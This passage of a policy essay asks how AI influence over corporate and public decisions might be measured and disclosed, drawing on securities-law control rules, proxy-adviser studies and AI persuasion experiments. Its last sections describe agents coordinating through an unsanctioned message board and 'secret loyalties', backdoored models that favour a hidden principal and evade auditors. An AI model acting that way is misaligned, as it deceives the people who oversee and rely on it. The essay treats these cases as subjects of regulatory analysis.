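| Chatbot that a director consults | Unofficial adviser | Perhaps, if its advice regularly influenced the board |
| Tool that drafts every board paper | Company secretary or outside consultant | Probably not, because both roles are excepted |
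| Agent that makes spending decisions | Purchasing manager | Not unless it could also decide matters such as borrowing or the business plan |

The change might cover only the chatbot, which is probably the least influential of the three. Parliament would also have to rewrite the exceptions. Abolishing them for AI would go too far, because thousands of companies would report the same few suppliers and readers would learn little about which companies had lost control of their decisions. The exceptions would have to distinguish between a tool that corrects the grammar of a board paper and one that determines what goes in it. That distinction depends on the facts of each company.

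### Certainty against coverage in Delaware

Delaware's lawyers disagree about how far the law should rely on facts of this kind. Under Delaware law, a controlling shareholder owes duties to the other shareholders, and courts may closely examine the controller's deals with the company. Before 2025, judges decided case by case whether someone with less than half of the votes had control. In 2024, a court found that Elon Musk, with about 22% of Tesla's votes, had controlled the company's decision on his pay, and it cancelled a package worth up to $55.8 billion. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas, and in 2025 Delaware changed its law, partly to stop other companies from leaving. The state's supreme court later reversed the cancellation.

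Under the new statute, a minority investor that cannot choose most of the board counts as a controller only if it meets the one-third minimum, has managerial authority over the company, and has power equivalent to that of a majority owner.

The case for the statute is that it lets investors plan. Bishop, Grace and Nili (2026), in *Influence Without Control*, interviewed ten leading corporate lawyers, who described growing uncertainty over when influence would count as control. After one trial, a court had found that a shareholder with only 13.3% had control. An investor who might later be judged a controller had to pay for approval procedures that could prove unnecessary, risk a lawsuit, or give up some of its shares or influence. An investor with 25% can now press for changes with much less worry. It can also deliberately stop just below a third, so the certainty helps investors who want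 to avoid a controller's duties as well as those who never had control.

J. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, argues that courts should judge control by how power works in practice. The first part of his *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2025) shows that American courts have done this since at least 1912, and that Delaware's stricter approach dates only from 2006. The second part (Laster, 2026) describes the 1930s case of Charles Guth, the president of the company Loft, who probably owned about 11% of it. The court based its finding that Guth dominated Loft on his position, his forceful personality and his relationships with the other directors, and didn't discuss his shareholding. Laster is defending his own position, since he wrote some of the recent decisions that followed this approach, but the older cases don't depend on his view of the newer ones.

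Laster also finds that Congress left "control" undefined in the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 because it thought nobody could list every way to exercise control. The SEC's definition, from 1948, covers the power to direct a company's management and policies through voting shares, "by contract, or otherwise". An adviser who owns no shares could in principle meet it, whereas Delaware's minimum of a third rules out any adviser who has neither shares nor a right to choose the board.

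A rule can combine numbers with judgment. Many of the statutes that Laster surveys use a percentage, often 10%, 20% or 25%, to presume that an investor has control. Federal banking rules also presume control at lower levels of voting power when the investor has other sources of influence, such as board seats or contracts. Delaware instead uses its number to exclude people who fall below it. A rule for AI influence could use a number to create a presumption, so that heavy use of AI led to a closer look and light use did not guarantee an exemption.

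Delaware's statute has not removed all the uncertainty either. The state's supreme court upheld it in February 2026 (Perla, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*). But Bishop and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether the new definition replaces the old test everywhere or applies only to the approval of certain deals. Under the narrower reading, a judge could still find that an investor with 28% of the votes was a controller.

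### Why judgment replaces counting

Neither the UK condition that covers advisers nor the SEC's definition sets a threshold. Lawmakers could set a percentage for advice, but they would first have to work out how to measure influence. They have chosen instead to give examples and let people judge.

Relying on judgment makes a disclosure rule less consistent and harder to enforce. Under the UK system, a company must assess its own dependence on other people, often before anyone has complained. Two honest companies with the same AI tool could reach opposite conclusions, and nobody could add up their answers to see whether AI influence was growing across an industry. Under section 13(d), the regulator can compare a shareholding and a date with the rule, but a company accused of failing to report an influential AI system could usually argue that its directors had read the advice and made up their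 own minds.

A rule could avoid some of these problems by requiring facts and leaving the conclusion about control to readers. Bell suggests a similar approach within companies, where boards could require managers to state whether they used AI to prepare a report or recommendation, how they obtained and checked the information, and whether they consider it reliable. A manager can answer these questions without deciding whether the AI had "significant influence", and a false answer is easier to prove than a mistaken judgment. However, the statements would go only to the board, and there is little sign that companies volunteer similar information to the public. Bell's researchers looked at the 21 largest listed Australian companies in April 2026 and found that reporting on AI was not yet a standard part of what they publish.

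## Measuring how far advice changes decisions

Regulators would need to rely less on judgment if they could measure how much advice changes decisions. Economists have tried to measure this for proxy advisers, the best known of which are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. A large fund owns shares in thousands of companies, and most of them hold their annual meetings in the same few months, so the fund often buys the advisers' voting recommendations instead of studying every ballot.

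Proxy advisers are the closest corporate parallel to an influential AI system, because they hold no votes and act only by influencing how others vote. Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees fund managers, complained in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026) that they can influence companies "without having to buy a single share of stock". How serious this complaint is depends on how many votes would have gone the other way with different advice, and voting records alone are not enough to determine that number.

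### A cutoff that worked like an experiment

Support for a resolution is usually much lower when ISS opposes it. But a company that pays its chief executive far too much will annoy both ISS and the shareholders, and some of those shareholders would have voted against the pay without any advice. Attributing the whole difference in support to ISS wrongly counts these shareholders as having followed its advice.

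In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko describes how she and Yao Shen got around this problem. In 2010 and 2011, ISS began its review of executive pay with a quick screen of each company's total shareholder return, meaning the change in its share price plus dividends, over one year and three years. ISS examined the pay in depth only if the returns fell below the median for similar companies. Companies just above and just below the median were alike in almost every way, but ISS scrutinised only those below it.

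Just above the cutoff, ISS opposed the pay at 10% of companies, and just below it at 25%. Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation cut support by 25 percentage points compared with a positive one. To see how such an estimate works, imagine 100 companies on each side:

| | Just above the cutoff | Just below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 100 | 100 |
| Negative recommendations | 10 | 25 |
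| Average support, compared with the first group | – | 3.75 points lower |

If nothing else differs between the groups, the fifteen extra negative recommendations caused the whole drop in support. The drop averages 3.75 points across all 100 companies, so the average drop at those fifteen companies is 3.75 ÷ 0.15 = 25 points.

The calculation fails if something else changes at the cutoff, and Malenko and Shen checked for this in several ways. Support did not jump at the cutoff in votes where ISS had not used the screen, or at other, made-up cutoffs. Pay and other company characteristics changed smoothly across the cutoff. They also tested whether companies had manipulated their returns to finish just above it. Even so, the estimate strictly applies only to companies near the median, in those two years, on that one question. Malenko thinks it may hold more widely, because ordinary regressions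 gave similar figures for other companies and later years.

The study compares one recommendation with its opposite, so it measures something close to latent influence, but over votes rather than outcomes. Suppose 92% of votes would support a pay package if ISS backed it, and 67% if ISS opposed it. The package passes either way, so counting only defeated resolutions would suggest that ISS had no influence, even though its advice moved a quarter of the votes. The advice may still change the pay. Malenko cites earlier research in which companies changed their pay practices once opposition passed about 20%, and in this example ISS's opposition raises it from 8% to 33%.

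The effect was larger at companies with many institutional shareholders, particularly those that held small positions or traded quickly. Such investors gain little from researching a vote themselves. ISS may still have advised them well, since its closer look may have found real faults in the pay. The pattern suggests that people rely on advice most when the decision matters least to them personally, which is worrying for an official with fifty files to clear in a day.

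### Why another estimate is much lower

In *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, a 2010 article, the law professors Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan estimated that an ISS recommendation moves only 6–10% of votes. They concluded that popular accounts greatly exaggerated the firm's power. If a law required advisers to report once they could move 20% of votes, this estimate would put ISS well below the threshold, while the other would put it well above.

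The type of vote probably explains part of the gap. Choi, Fisch and Kahan studied uncontested director elections, in which a fund can support a candidate by default and rarely needs help. A pay package may involve pages of bonus formulas, so a summary and a recommendation are more useful. Their data also came from a different period, 2005 and 2006, when American shareholders seldom voted on executive pay.

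The effect of the method is less obvious. Choi, Fisch and Kahan used regressions, which compare companies with different recommendations after adjusting for facts that investors care about, such as a director's poor attendance. Critics usually object that regressions miss some of these facts and so attribute to ISS votes it did not move. That can't explain why their estimate is lower than Malenko and Shen's, because it would make the estimate too high. The estimate could be too low if shareholders learned about the poor attendance from ISS, because the adjustment would then attribute to the attendance record votes that ISS had moved. However, Malenko and Shen's own regressions gave nearly the same answer as their cutoff method, which makes method a weaker explanation than the type of vote or the period. Because the two studies differ in all three respects, comparing them can't show how much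 each one matters.

An adviser's influence varies with the question, so a researcher cannot measure it once and record a single figure in a register. ISS may move a quarter of the votes on one question and under a tenth on another. The influence of an AI system that drafts both parking and planning decisions could easily vary as much.

### Votes cast by default

Some fund managers give a voting platform a standing instruction to follow the proxy adviser's recommendations unless somebody steps in, a practice that critics call robo-voting. In the full speech, reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, Daly says that many managers treat the recommendations as default instructions. They can override the default, but he points out that overriding any default takes effort.

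If a fraction *d* of votes is set to follow the adviser automatically, and managers override a fraction *o* of those, the adviser controls *d*(1 − *o*) of the total. With 30% of votes set this way and one in six of them overridden, the adviser controls 25%, as large as the effect that Malenko and Shen found. The effect in their data could have come from automatic voting, from managers who read the advice and found it convincing, or from both. Their method measures how many votes moved and cannot distinguish between these causes.

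Daly asks whether clients should worry when a manager's votes on non-routine matters are almost identical to a proxy adviser's standard policy. He also raises the concern that managers who habitually follow an adviser could become part of a group under section 13(d). But a high follow rate could simply reflect agreement. A standing instruction to follow the adviser is much better evidence of influence, because it shows how the manager would vote if the advice changed and nobody intervened.

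A rule for AI could use this because many AI agents work the same way, for example by sending a payment unless a manager stops it within a day. Without running an experiment, an organisation could report the share of such decisions that take effect by default (*d*) and the share of those that people override (*o*). Like latent influence, *d*(1 − *o*) is a better guide to the effects of small changes in the advice than to those of sudden, large ones.

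### When the adviser moves in-house

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm cut ties with ISS and Glass Lewis. Fortune (2026) reported that the business, which manages more than $7 trillion, would instead use Proxy IQ, an internal AI voting platform. The tool analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to an internal memo described by Private Banker International. In the memo, JPMorgan called itself the first major investment firm to stop relying on outside proxy advisers for its American votes. A company spokesperson told Banking Dive that the switch would be complete by the end of March. Alliance Advisors notes that several other large managers are also using AI to help bring their research and voting in-house.

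Daly welcomed this use of AI in his speech the same week. In the text on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he imagines an agent that reads hundreds of company filings, compares them with a manager's stated values and recommends votes at almost no cost. He adds that people would need to review the output, and that managers should consider transparency and whether anyone could audit the system. He was speaking for himself, so his remarks do not bind fund managers.

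In its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, dated 2 December 2026, the SEC repeats that a manager who accepts the power to vote must understand the client's objectives and vote in the client's best interest. The manager should also investigate enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. These duties concern the vote, not the source of the advice, so they should apply equally to a vote based on an AI tool's analysis. The guidance also tells a manager who hires a proxy advisory firm to review how that firm handles conflicts of interest. It is less clear what the equivalent review would be for a tool that the manager builds itself, since there is no outside firm to review.

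Much of the guidance is about voting less. With the informed consent of a client that has a passive strategy, such as an index fund, a manager can agree not to vote, to only abstain, or to vote only on certain matters. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes two further options. Under pass-through voting, investors in the fund state their preferences or choose a voting policy from a menu. Under mirror voting, the fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders.

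Mirror voting can extend a proxy adviser's influence to a fund that never bought its advice. Suppose other shareholders cast 80 votes and a fund casts 20 in the same proportions. If ISS persuades 20 of the 80 to switch from yes to no, support among the other shareholders falls by 25 percentage points, so the fund switches five of its votes too. ISS has then moved 25 of the 100 votes. AI influence can spread similarly when one agency copies the decisions of another that uses an AI system, and this influence would not appear in the copying agency's usage logs.

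The day after the guidance, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that managers remain responsible for their votes even when they use proxy advisers, and urged them to depend less on any single source of advice (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026). Replacing two shared advisers with a separate tool at each firm might reduce that dependence, though perhaps by much less if several of the tools run on the same model.

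Outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened, because an in-house tool removes most of what Malenko and Shen had to work with:

| What a researcher needs | ISS in 2010–2011 | An in-house AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation on each vote | Many clients received it | Only the firm has it |
| The votes themselves | Companies publish totals and US funds publish their own votes | The same |
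| A near-random difference in advice | The cutoff in ISS's guidelines | None that outsiders know of |

Without the recommendations, an outsider cannot even calculate a follow rate. They could compare JPMorgan's votes before and after the switch, but any change might have another cause. President Trump ordered a review of the rules on proxy advisers in December 2025, so every large manager had reasons to reconsider its votes that season. Comparing JPMorgan with managers who kept their old advisers will also get harder, since fewer remain. According to Mercer, Glass Lewis will stop offering standard voting guidelines from 2027 and move its clients to individual ones, so it will no longer have a single recommendation to study.

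Updates to the tool might be a partial substitute for the cutoff. If the firm published the date of each new model version, along with the old and new versions' recommendations on the same set of ballots, a researcher could find the ballots on which the recommendations differed and check whether the votes changed with them. This would cost the firm little, but the firm would have to be willing or required to do it.

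### Persuasion by chatbots

The largest experiments on AI influence involve members of the public and mostly measure opinions. Researchers can randomly assign who talks to the AI, so they do not need to find a naturally occurring cutoff.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model, typically for about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A month after participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

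A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

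That result suggests that the AI won largely by giving more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong. An official who finds an AI system's briefing thorough may therefore have learned little about whether to trust it.

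The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

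The fading of these effects matters less for decisions than for opinions. The charity kept the money, and an official who refuses a permit after a persuasive briefing has still refused it even if they later feel differently. People at work may also consult the same system every day, whereas these experiments tested very few conversations. If each conversation added 10 points and 40% of the effect survived each month, someone who had one conversation a month would eventually level off about 17 points from where they started. With one conversation a week, the shift would be more than 50 points. Effects probably do not simply add up like this, but the experiments do not show what happens instead.

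These points also aren't directly comparable with the 25 points for ISS. A shift of 13 points on an agreement scale might mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, and it doesn't show how many would have voted differently. Changes in opinion also don't reliably predict what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI persuasion raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments found no evidence of a correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so research on how AI changes an agency's decisions will have to measure the decisions themselves.

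### Professionals who follow AI advice

Experiments on professionals are much smaller, but some come closer to measuring latent influence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but twelve of the next forty were deliberately wrong.

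| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the system's suggestions were correct, but the results with wrong suggestions showed that the least experienced readers relied on it far more. The difference between the two columns is a rough estimate of latent influence, if the images with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest. It is about 60 percentage points for the inexperienced readers and 37 for the very experienced. A hospital that checked accuracy only while the system was working well would miss this difference.

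Officials may behave differently. In their 2023 article *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants, giving some a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent prediction from a human expert. They found no evidence that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, which may have made people wary. Because the experiment only compared two sources of advice, participants could also have deferred heavily to both. Neither study followed its participants over time, so neither shows whether deference grows as people get used to a system.

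The imaginary agency that consults an AI system on 800 applications a year could run a test like the mammogram study on its own staff. It would take closed cases, randomly choose whether the system advises approval or refusal, and compare how often officials approve under each. If officials approve 80% of applications when advised to approve and 20% when advised to refuse, latent influence over these cases is 60%. Using closed cases avoids harming applicants, but officials may be less careful than usual if they know nothing is at stake, or more careful if they suspect a test.

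A test of exercised influence would withhold the advice instead, but its results are easy to misread. Suppose the system's advice turns 60 approvals into refusals and 36 refusals into approvals. That changes 96 of the 800 decisions, or 12%, but the approval rate falls by only 3 percentage points because most of the changes cancel out. An agency that compared only the overall rates with and without advice would greatly underestimate the influence. It could instead give the same files to two officials, one with the advice and one without, and allow for how often two officials disagree anyway.

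Either test needs many cases. The agency may need nearly 770 applications in each group to estimate a difference in approval rates to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. That is almost two years of its AI-assisted work, and the result would cover only one kind of decision.

### From one decision to a whole institution

Even a precise figure for individuals does not measure how far an AI system can change the decisions of the institution they work in. Suppose all seven directors on a board consult the same system and support a proposal it recommends. Suppose also that if the system had advised against the proposal, each director would have switched independently with the same probability. The proposal fails if at least four switch, which happens about 7% of the time when each has a 25% chance of switching and about 71% of the time when each has a 60% chance. Majority voting therefore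 makes the board less likely than a single director to change its decision when the system's influence is weak, and more likely when it is strong.

Real directors do not decide independently. The board may be safer than these figures suggest if one director spots a flaw in the advice and tells the others, but less safe if they all find the same briefing convincing and each takes the others' agreement as confirmation. None of these experiments tested an organisation with a hierarchy, a legal department and informal debate among colleagues, so they don't show which effect is stronger. They also don't cover the slower process that concerns Kulveit and colleagues, in which staff lose the skills they would need to disagree.

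Experiments also work better for decisions that are made many times. An agency with thousands of similar applications can compare groups of them, but a government decides only once whether to build a particular railway. The most important decisions often have the fewest comparable cases. Researchers could ask several officials to work through such a decision separately with different advice, but they would learn more about those officials than about what the cabinet would have done.

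Results can also become outdated quickly. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they believed to be the same size. In a direct comparison, the newer version was about 3.5 points more persuasive. An organisation using the model might have noticed only a new date in its name, but any earlier measurement would have been out of date. Malenko and Shen's article on ISS appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2016, about five years after the 2010 and 2011 votes it studied.

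The influence of advice can therefore be measured, but only through an experiment or a natural experiment, for one kind of decision at a time, and usually after a delay. An investor who crosses 5% can work that out on the day of the purchase, but an organisation could not be expected to know so quickly that it had passed a threshold of latent influence. A rule for AI influence could more reasonably require the organisation to report facts it already has, such as which decisions take effect by default and when the model changed, and to run periodic tests where there are enough decisions.

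## Naming the holder of the influence

Someone has to sign a report of AI influence and answer for its accuracy. An investor who files Schedule 13D knows what they own and why they bought it, and a prosecutor can charge them if they lie. With AI influence, one party may know how large the influence is, another may have a purpose for it, and a third may be the one a court can punish.

### What an investor signs for

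Under the version of Schedule 13D in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a person who files must give their name, address, occupation and citizenship, and disclose any criminal convictions from the past five years other than minor ones such as traffic offences. A company must give these details for its directors, its executive officers and anyone who controls it, so a chain of companies should lead to named people.

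Filers must also state the purpose of the purchase in Item 4 of the form, including any plans to buy more shares, merge or liquidate the company, sell important assets, replace directors or change the dividend. Failure to disclose can lead to civil or criminal action. The SEC (2023) repeats its earlier warning that a control purpose reflects the filer's state of mind, and that filers have incentives to reveal less. But their conduct can reveal a purpose they haven't disclosed. Akin Gump's *SEC Charges Corporate Insiders in Going-Privates for Failing to Update Schedule 13Ds* (2015) describes cases against insiders who had allegedly worked to take companies private without updating their filings.

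The SEC's staff confirmed in July 2025 that an investor whose stake passes 5% must file even if they never intended it to. A rule for AI could likewise require a report of influence that nobody intended, but someone would still have to sign the report.

### Five candidates

The size of the holding depends on who or what is named as the holder. In the imaginary agency that decides 1,000 applications a year, officials consult an AI system on 800, and opposite advice would change 480 outcomes. Suppose ten officials share the consultations equally, a fresh copy of the model handles each application, and 2,000 similar agencies use the same model.

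| Who counts as the holder | Outcomes that opposite advice would change | Share of one agency's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | At most 1 | 0.1% |
| One official giving instructions | 48 | 4.8% |
| The agency | 480 | 48% |
| The model or its developer | 960,000 across all the agencies | 48% |

If the rule had a 5% threshold and treated each official as a separate holder, none of the 2,000 agencies would produce a report.

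**The model.** A model is a large file of numbers that can run in many places at once. It normally has no record of how many institutions use it, so it could not report the size of its own holding. It could state its purpose on request, but the statement would be weak evidence because training shapes its answers about its aims as well as its other behaviour. It also cannot pay a fine or go to prison. *AI Integrity* (2026), which compares threats to AI systems from different kinds of attacker, lists retraining, modification and decommissioning as the consequences for a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. These measures may stop the behaviour, but the developer and its customers would bear the loss.

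**One running copy.** The copy that handles an application has the applicant's file and the official's instructions, so it is the best place to look for the reason behind one piece of advice. But it may run for only a few minutes, and it has no access to the other 799 cases. A rule that treated each copy as a holder would miss the total influence, which the rule is meant to show. Treating a copy as a holder would make more sense if it managed a budget for six months, though a person would still have to sign for it.

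A developer is a legal person with money to lose. It can report what it trained the model to do, when it changed the model and, if the model runs on its own servers, roughly how many customers use it. It usually can't tell whether an official followed the model's advice, and it can't see who runs an open-weight model. The UK register would normally exempt it as a supplier. Its statement of purpose could also be honest but wrong if someone tampered with the training data without its knowledge. *AI Integrity* lists disgruntled employees and foreign states among those who might gain access to that data without permission.

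**The organisation using the model**, here the agency, knows which decisions it makes and which of them take effect by default. There is also a precedent for holding it responsible, since fund managers already answer for votes that follow a proxy adviser's recommendations. But the agency is the institution whose control is in doubt. Section 13(d) requires the buyer to report, whereas here the target would have to report on itself, as UK companies do when they identify their own controllers. Officials who have stopped questioning the model's advice may not notice how much it affects them, and they cannot see that 1,999 other agencies rely on the same model.

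**The person giving instructions** most resembles an investor, because they have a purpose, know what it is and can go to prison for lying about it. If an official tells the system to favour a friend's applications, that official is plainly the one to name. But instructions explain less of the system's behaviour as tasks become broader. An official who types "assess these applications fairly" hasn't explained why borderline cases go one way rather than the other. When one AI agent assigns work to another, perhaps no person wrote the instructions that mattered.

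None of the five could complete the whole form, but a rule could divide it between the agency and the developer. The agency would sign for its decisions and how it makes them, and the developer for the model's intended behaviour, its version dates and the number of organisations the developer supplies. Each would answer only for facts it knows, and a regulator could match the two parts by the model's name. The divided form would still miss an aim that nobody intended or has noticed.

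### Looking for whoever benefits

Investigators of financial crime have long had to find the people behind companies. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax abuse, describes four ways in which AI might complicate the search:

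| Who registers the company | Who controls it | Closest existing problem |
|---|---|---|
| A person with an AI-generated false identity | That person | Nominees, who lend their names to hide the real owner |
| AI, on a person's behalf | That person | Shelf companies, which people set up in bulk to sell later |
| A person | AI | No close match |
| AI | AI | No close match |

A company can already have no person in its ownership records. Someone can set up Company A, have it set up and own Company B, and then transfer their shares in A to B. The two companies now own each other, but the founder is still the beneficial owner because they run the bank accounts and sign the contracts. A person who programs a company to buy gold whenever gold falls below a set price is likewise that company's beneficial owner.

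It becomes difficult to name who holds the influence when AI makes decisions that even its developers cannot predict, explain or control. A founder who only paid for the AI service may then have no real influence over the company. The founder could still be legally registered as its owner, but the Tax Justice Network also imagines a case in which someone asks an open-source AI to make money and the AI sets up companies that this person does not own. In *Predictions and facts*, Open Ownership, which advises governments on company registers, knew of no company that AI had owned and controlled without human involvement. It still expects AI to affect who must be reported, because most legal definitions of beneficial ownership include control.

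The Tax Justice Network proposes registering any person who benefits from the company, especially financially. Colombia already includes benefits, such as a right to dividends, in its definition of a beneficial owner. Registers might then need to collect details of companies' assets, bank accounts and payments. On a smaller scale, Schedule 13D requires filers to disclose whether anyone else is known to have a right to the dividends or sale proceeds, and to name that person if the interest exceeds 5% of the class.

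This proposal would work well against a person who hides behind an AI system to make money, since the money has to reach them eventually. It would also give people harmed by the company somebody to sue. It assumes that people will keep trying to collect the gains from the AI they use, which is a reasonable guess for most companies in the near future.

Suppose that a company's AI manager has accidentally learned in training to win as many contracts as possible. The company earns £1 million a year, spends £980,000 of it on bidding for more work and pays the remaining £20,000 to its founder. The register would list the founder, who makes no decisions. If the founder received nothing, there would be nobody to list, unless the law also counted suppliers such as the landlord and the electricity company as beneficiaries. A large company with no beneficiary would look odd enough to investigate, but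 the £20,000 payment makes the entry look normal, and readers could not learn from it that the company was being run to win contracts.

The proposal fits public institutions even less well. If an AI system makes an agency slightly harsher on borderline applications, nobody receives a dividend. Some rivals of the rejected applicants may gain, but they did nothing to cause the change. Asking who benefits is therefore a poor way to find out what is influencing the decisions, although it is a good way to find someone to pay for damage.

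### When several holders count as one

There may also be no single holder to name because the influence is spread among many. Suppose three funds with 4% of a company each agree to vote together. None holds more than 5%, but as a group they hold 12% and must report. The SEC explains in its 2023 release that Congress wanted to stop investors from evading the rule by coordinating while each stayed at or below the threshold. Jenner & Block's *SEC Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* adds that any shares a member buys after the group forms count towards the group's total.

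The SEC considered amending its rule on groups in 2023 but issued guidance instead. Investors can form a group without an express agreement, but there must be evidence, such as an informal arrangement or coordination, of a common purpose to buy, hold, vote or sell the shares. Similar actions alone are not conclusive, and coincidental contact is not enough.

Under the guidance, investors do not form a group merely by discussing a company with each other or its managers, by jointly submitting a non-binding proposal, or by listening to an activist who wants their support. An investor can also announce a plan to vote for an activist's candidates without joining the activist's group. But a group may form if someone who is about to file a Schedule 13D privately tells others about the filing in order to make them buy, and they buy because of it.

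The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14366* (11 December 2025) raises the question of whether a shared adviser can also create a group. It says that ISS and Glass Lewis control more than 90% of the market for proxy advice, and that clients often follow their advice. It instructs the SEC's chair to analyse whether, and when, a proxy adviser "serves as a vehicle for investment advisers to coordinate and augment their voting decisions" and thereby makes those investment advisers a group under section 13(d). This is the nearest legal precedent for adding up one AI model's influence across all its users, but the order does not settle the question. Its main complaint is also about the proxy advisers' purpose, since it accuses them of pursuing political agendas on diversity and the environment.

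Under the 2023 guidance, clients who separately buy the same voting recommendations are probably not a group. They vote alike, but each has its own reason for buying the advice, such as saving money on research. The case for calling them a group would be stronger if several funds had chosen an adviser, or asked it to write a voting policy, so that they could vote together.

A wider definition of a group would be hard to comply with, because each member has its own duty to report and a fund that bought standard advice would have no list of the other buyers. Adding up whole shareholdings would also exaggerate the adviser's influence. If three clients hold 12% of the votes between them and the advice changes a quarter of those votes, as one study of ISS found for executive pay, the adviser has changed 3% of the company's votes.

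### Copies of one model

Copies of one AI model can produce the same pattern on a much larger scale. Thousands of institutions with no agreement among them may receive advice that leans the same way, even on questions nobody at the developer has considered.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given creditworthy applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they all follow the same model and give it the same file, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. No lender has become less accurate, but an applicant wrongly refused by one can no longer get a loan by applying to another.

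The natural objection is that lenders can share an error without sharing a purpose, just as thermometers from a faulty batch may all read two degrees too high. The group rule applies to investors who coordinate to stay under a threshold, whereas these lenders have hidden nothing and may not know that they use the same model. Calling them a group would mislead readers into thinking they had a common plan.

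This seems right as an argument about section 13(d), and it is a good reason not to borrow the word "group". But it does not follow that a rule for AI should count every copy separately. The applicant is refused five times whether or not anyone planned it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose influence without anybody intending it, and a rule that added holdings together only after finding a common purpose would not cover such cases.

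A regulator could instead ask whether a single change to the model would change all the decisions. If one update would turn refusals into approvals at 2,000 agencies, their decisions depend on one source, and it makes sense to count the influence as one holding. Some agencies may have given the model their own instructions or trained it further, so the count should include only the decisions that the same update would change. This test also suggests that the developer should report the total, since it is normally the one able to make the update. With an open-weight model, nobody can update every copy, but a flaw in the original file could still affect them all.

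A regulator also cannot assume that copies never coordinate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in supposedly separate environments had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

### Secret loyalties

The comparison with hidden shareholders works best when somebody has secretly made a widely used model serve a particular person or organisation. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a model's intentionally instilled, undisclosed tendency to advance a specific actor's interests. This actor, called the principal, might be a state, a company or an executive at the model's developer.

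Secret loyalties vary in when they operate and in what the model does. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert a particular security flaw into code whenever a certain password appears. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities to help the principal in every conversation and choose its own way to do so.

The principal resembles an investor who holds shares through thousands of nominees. Each organisation that uses the model seems to decide for itself, but one actor's interests affect all their decisions. A regulator could name that actor, describe the purpose and perhaps bring a prosecution. The model's copies would also count as one holder on either test, because they share both a purpose and a cause.

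In small experiments that the research agenda attributes to Lamerton and Roger (2026), researchers have already trained models from the open-weight Qwen-2.5 family to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models and observe their answers could not tell them from normal models under realistic conditions. Asking the models directly about the loyalty never revealed it, even when the auditors knew its broad structure. A rule that relied on a model's own statement of purpose would have missed all of these loyalties.

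The agenda's closest example from a deployed model is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from information the model had about its origin. If so, the behavior was not a secret loyalty, because nobody had planted it. A user who received a slanted answer would have had no way to tell whether the slant was planted, so a statement of purpose from the developer would be useful even if it were hard to check.

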